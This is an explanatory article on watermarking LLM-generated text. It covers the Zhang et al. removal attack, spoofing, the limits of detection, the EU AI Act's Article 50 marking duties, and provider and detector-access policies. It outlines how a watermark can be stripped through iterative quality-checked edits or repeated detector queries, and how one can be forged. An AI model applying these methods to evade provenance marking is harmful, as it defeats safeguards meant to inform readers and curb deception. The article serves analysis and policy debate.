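Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any text watermark without making the text noticeably worse. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The attack relies on four assumptions. First, the attacker can tell whether an altered answer is still as good as the original. This is often easier than writing a good answer, and another language model can do the checking. Second, the attacker can make small random changes, such as deleting a phrase and asking a small model to fill the gap, and a fair share of these changes preserve quality. Third, by combining many such changes, the attacker can reach most of the good answers to the prompt. Fourth, the detector rarely gives false positives, so only a small share of those good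 answers would count as watermarked.

Given these premises, an attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly making small changes to the text and undoing any that lower its quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers, so it very probably has no watermark. Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove three earlier text watermarks, including the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with only a minor loss of quality. SynthID-Text was not among them, but the argument doesn't depend on the details of the watermarking scheme.

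The premise about small changes is the easiest to dispute, because a small change to a proof or a computer program often breaks it, whereas an essay has many good versions that differ by a phrase. But text with so few good versions usually carries a weak watermark anyway. A more practical objection is that the attack may take hundreds of steps, and the result may no longer make the same points as the original, since it only has to be a good answer to the prompt. Someone willing to do that much work could often have used a model without a watermark instead.

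The argument also doesn't apply to people who don't try to remove the watermark. A student who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged leaves the watermark intact, and so does a website that publishes thousands of unedited articles. The measurements above show that a detector can identify most such text if it is long enough and the model had enough choice of words.

The opposite attack, spoofing, makes text carry a provider's watermark although the provider's model did not write it. Dathathri and colleagues list this as an unsolved weakness. A crude version needs no special skill. Adding the word "not" to a 200-token answer disturbs only about five positions, so the answer will probably still test positive even if its meaning is reversed.

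## What a detected mark proves, and what the law requires

A positive test does not prove who wrote a text. The watermark may be forged or, more commonly, a person may have written the text and then used a language model to proofread, translate or rewrite it.

### Four signs of AI involvement

A watermark such as SynthID-Text is in the words themselves, so it survives when someone copies the text into an email or another document. Only people with the key, or with access to the provider's detector, can find it.

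C2PA Content Credentials are signed provenance records attached to a file as metadata under an open industry standard. Anthropic adds one when Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, and any C2PA-aware tool can read it. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove the record, and text copied out of a document doesn't carry it, so credentials suit images better than a chatbot's answers.

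A visible label is a notice to readers, such as "AI-generated" under a headline. Readers can see it without a detector, but somebody has to add it and anyone can delete it.

Post hoc detectors such as Pangram can flag text that has no watermark, but the result is a guess based on stylistic habits. Anthropic's examples of these habits include frequent use of the word "quietly".

### What a mark proves in four cases

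Suppose that someone tests four texts with a SynthID-Text detector and the right key for the chatbot in question:

| Text | Source of the ideas | Source of the words | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essay, proofread by the chatbot | Human | Nearly all human | Negative |
| Human text, translated by the chatbot | Human | Chatbot | Positive |
| Chatbot's essay, rewritten by hand | Chatbot | Human | Negative |
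| Essay from an unmarked open-weight model | Model | Model | Negative |

When a chatbot corrects the grammar of a student's essay, it generates the whole essay again but copies nearly every token from the original. It gives each copied token a probability close to 100%, so the watermark can rarely change which token is chosen. If the student's word has a probability of 99% at every step, a one-layer tournament shifts the score of a 1,000-word essay by only about 0.36 standard errors. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 2% of such essays. Anthropic likewise expects that a handful of corrections may be too few to detect. A request to "improve" the essay makes the watermark easier to detect, because the chatbot then chooses many more of the words.

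When a chatbot translates a text, it chooses every word, although the original limits its options. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark. If a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, a detector could therefore find the watermark even though the argument and evidence are entirely the researcher's own.

A student who rewrites a chatbot's essay by hand in new words keeps its ideas and structure but removes the watermark. Anthropic considers it arguable whether such a text still counts as AI-generated. A teacher who wanted the student to work out the argument would probably say it does. Lighter editing has less predictable results, because changing a quarter of the words removes most of the signal.

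Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model controls how the software draws tokens and can leave out the watermark, in which case there is no pattern to detect. Text from another company's watermarked chatbot would also test negative, because that company uses a different key.

A positive result is evidence that a particular provider's model chose many of the words. It can't show who had the ideas, or whether the writer broke any rule by using the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The watermark also contains no information about the user.

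A negative result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, though for a long passage it makes it less likely that someone pasted the text unedited from that one chatbot. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its file verification tool, which can miss content from unsupported products or files that have lost their metadata.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

AI companies' 2023 promises to the White House were voluntary, so OpenAI was free to hold back its first text watermark for fear of losing customers and wrongly flagging human writing. European Union law now requires AI-generated text to be marked.

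Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read and make sure people can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may rely on that model's watermark, but it remains responsible for complying. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

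The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work alongside other providers' systems). The law requires this only as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take account of cost and the state of the art. This qualification matters for text because no current watermark survives thorough rewriting.

The article has three exemptions. It doesn't apply to systems that help with standard editing, to systems that don't substantially alter what the user put in, or to certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The guidelines, which are not binding, give examples:

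| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling corrections | Summaries |
| Minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translations | New text written from a prompt |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | |
| Single words and image captions | |

Some text that the law exempts still carries a watermark. Translations, for example, are exempt because they preserve the author's meaning, but the model chooses the words, so the watermark is clear.

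A separate rule, Article 50(4), covers visible labels. Organisations that use AI systems professionally must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if it reviewed the article and took editorial responsibility for it, but the chatbot's provider would still have to put a machine-readable mark in the text.

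The starting date also depends on when the system went on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, added Article 111(4) to the AI Act. The article gave providers until 2 December 2026 to bring systems already on the market before 2 August into compliance. Newer systems had no grace period.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act doesn't specify which technique providers must use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* contains more detailed commitments. Six independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can demonstrate compliance more simply, because regulators will focus on whether they follow the code.

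For most content, the code requires signatories to combine several marking techniques, such as signed metadata and a watermark. The law firm Bristows notes that free-form text is an exception. This makes sense for a chatbot's answer, which often has no file to carry metadata. Another law firm, Freshfields, says the code asks for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. That is still fairly short for reliable detection, as OpenAI's tests showed.

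Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Freshfields describes an exception for systems with fewer than a million monthly users if running the detector is expensive. For free-form text, the law firm PLMJ says the code treats watermark detection as less reliable and restricts access to specialists. The compliance company Kaamel says this restriction is temporary and optional, and that providers must explain who can get access and on what terms.

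Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and said there were around 190 signatories, including several other large AI companies. OpenAI also refers to its "commitments under the Code".

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text. They rely on visible notices and hidden labels in file metadata, and encourage watermarks without requiring them.

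### What the companies now do

Anthropic said on 14 August 2026 that it would apply its version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists watermark support for old and new Claude models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Six older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as the temperature.

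OpenAI set out a narrower plan on 5 October. It would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can choose whether to turn the watermark on. Some of these developers will themselves be providers under the AI Act, so they will need to use this watermark or comply another way. OpenAI marks images and audio with Google's SynthID but uses its own method, textGrain, for text.

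These choices affect what a missing mark means. ChatGPT text written for a user in Chicago may carry no watermark even if someone later publishes it in Paris, but text from a supported Claude model should carry one in both places.

Google was watermarking Gemini's text long before the law required it. InfoQ (2026) listed the system as part of Gemini's production infrastructure in August 2026. Google launched its SynthID Detector portal in 2025 with a waiting list for testers.

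Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that need to check their own output. Anyone can use the company's free checker for Content Credentials in files. OpenAI also has a public verification tool, which it extended from images to audio in July.

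### Who should be able to test a text?

The Commission's guidelines say that providers must both mark content and make detection available "to the persons potentially exposed to the content", which for a chatbot's text could be almost anyone. However, the Code of Practice lets providers restrict text detectors to experts for now.

In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) argued in October that the law's promise to inform people depends on detectors that most of them can't access. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reported for EUobserver on 2 December that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

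However, an open detector could let someone remove a watermark by changing a few words at a time and retesting until the result was negative. They could forge one by submitting many texts and using the scores to learn which word choices the key favours. An expert study for the European Commission (2026) counts the difficulty of learning and forging a mark as part of its reliability. Untrained users might also treat a positive result as proof of cheating.

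The case for keeping the key secret is stronger than the case for restricting the detector. Publishing the key would let anyone produce text that tests positive. A provider can run tests on its own servers without revealing the key, and can make attacks harder by limiting the number of tests or hiding the exact score. Keeping the key secret is harder under one of the Commission's longer-term goals, a standard detector that people can run on their own devices. SynthID-Text uses the same key for watermarking and detection, so a detector on someone's laptop would have to contain a key that its owner might extract.

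Restricting access to a detector also has drawbacks. It does little to stop careful cheats, who can rewrite a text without using one. Anthropic's preview is open to educational organisations but not to individual students, so a university could accuse a student on the basis of a test that the student can't repeat.

Even open detectors would be awkward to use if every provider had its own. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own key. A reader would have to check a hundred detectors. If each had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, a human-written text would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. Lowering that chance to about 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01% per detector, and each detector would then miss more watermarked text. Freshfields says the code gives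 providers several ways to make their detectors work together, including a shared system run by a group of signatories.

### The dispute over mandatory marking

Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the law will mainly hurt people who use AI responsibly. He uses AI to review and edit articles but not to write them, and fears that a watermark will lead people to ignore how someone used AI and consider only whether they did. People hostile to any use of AI could then accuse others of cheating. He thinks the EU was responding to a fear of deepfakes that has turned out to be largely exaggerated.

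Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude's watermark covers proofread text, which the law exempts, while a newspaper can publish a wholly AI-written article without a label. A light correction usually leaves too little signal to detect, which weakens the point about proofreading. Translation is a better example. The newspaper comparison treats labelling and marking as one duty, but they are separate, and the chatbot's provider would still have to put a machine-readable mark in the unlabelled article.

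The Commission's guidelines say the law aims to reduce deception, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to help people make informed decisions about what they read. They also say marking should record how content was made without processing information about its creator. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, the sociologist Erz (2026) argued that many critics misunderstand either what watermarking does or what the law is for. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomed the move towards transparency but warned of a risk.

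Wider access to the detector would address Ball's and Aaronson's criticisms, but it would also let more people make the accusations that Masnick fears. Clear rules about what a positive result means would help with both concerns. A university could start by refusing to treat a positive result as sufficient evidence of cheating.

The risk of false accusations is smaller when nobody is judging an individual writer. Under the guidelines, large online platforms are expected to use the marks to find AI-generated disinformation. Unlike a teacher judging one essay, a platform checking whether a chatbot wrote most of the posts from a network of 5,000 accounts can average out mistakes about single posts, as long as it knows roughly how often they happen.
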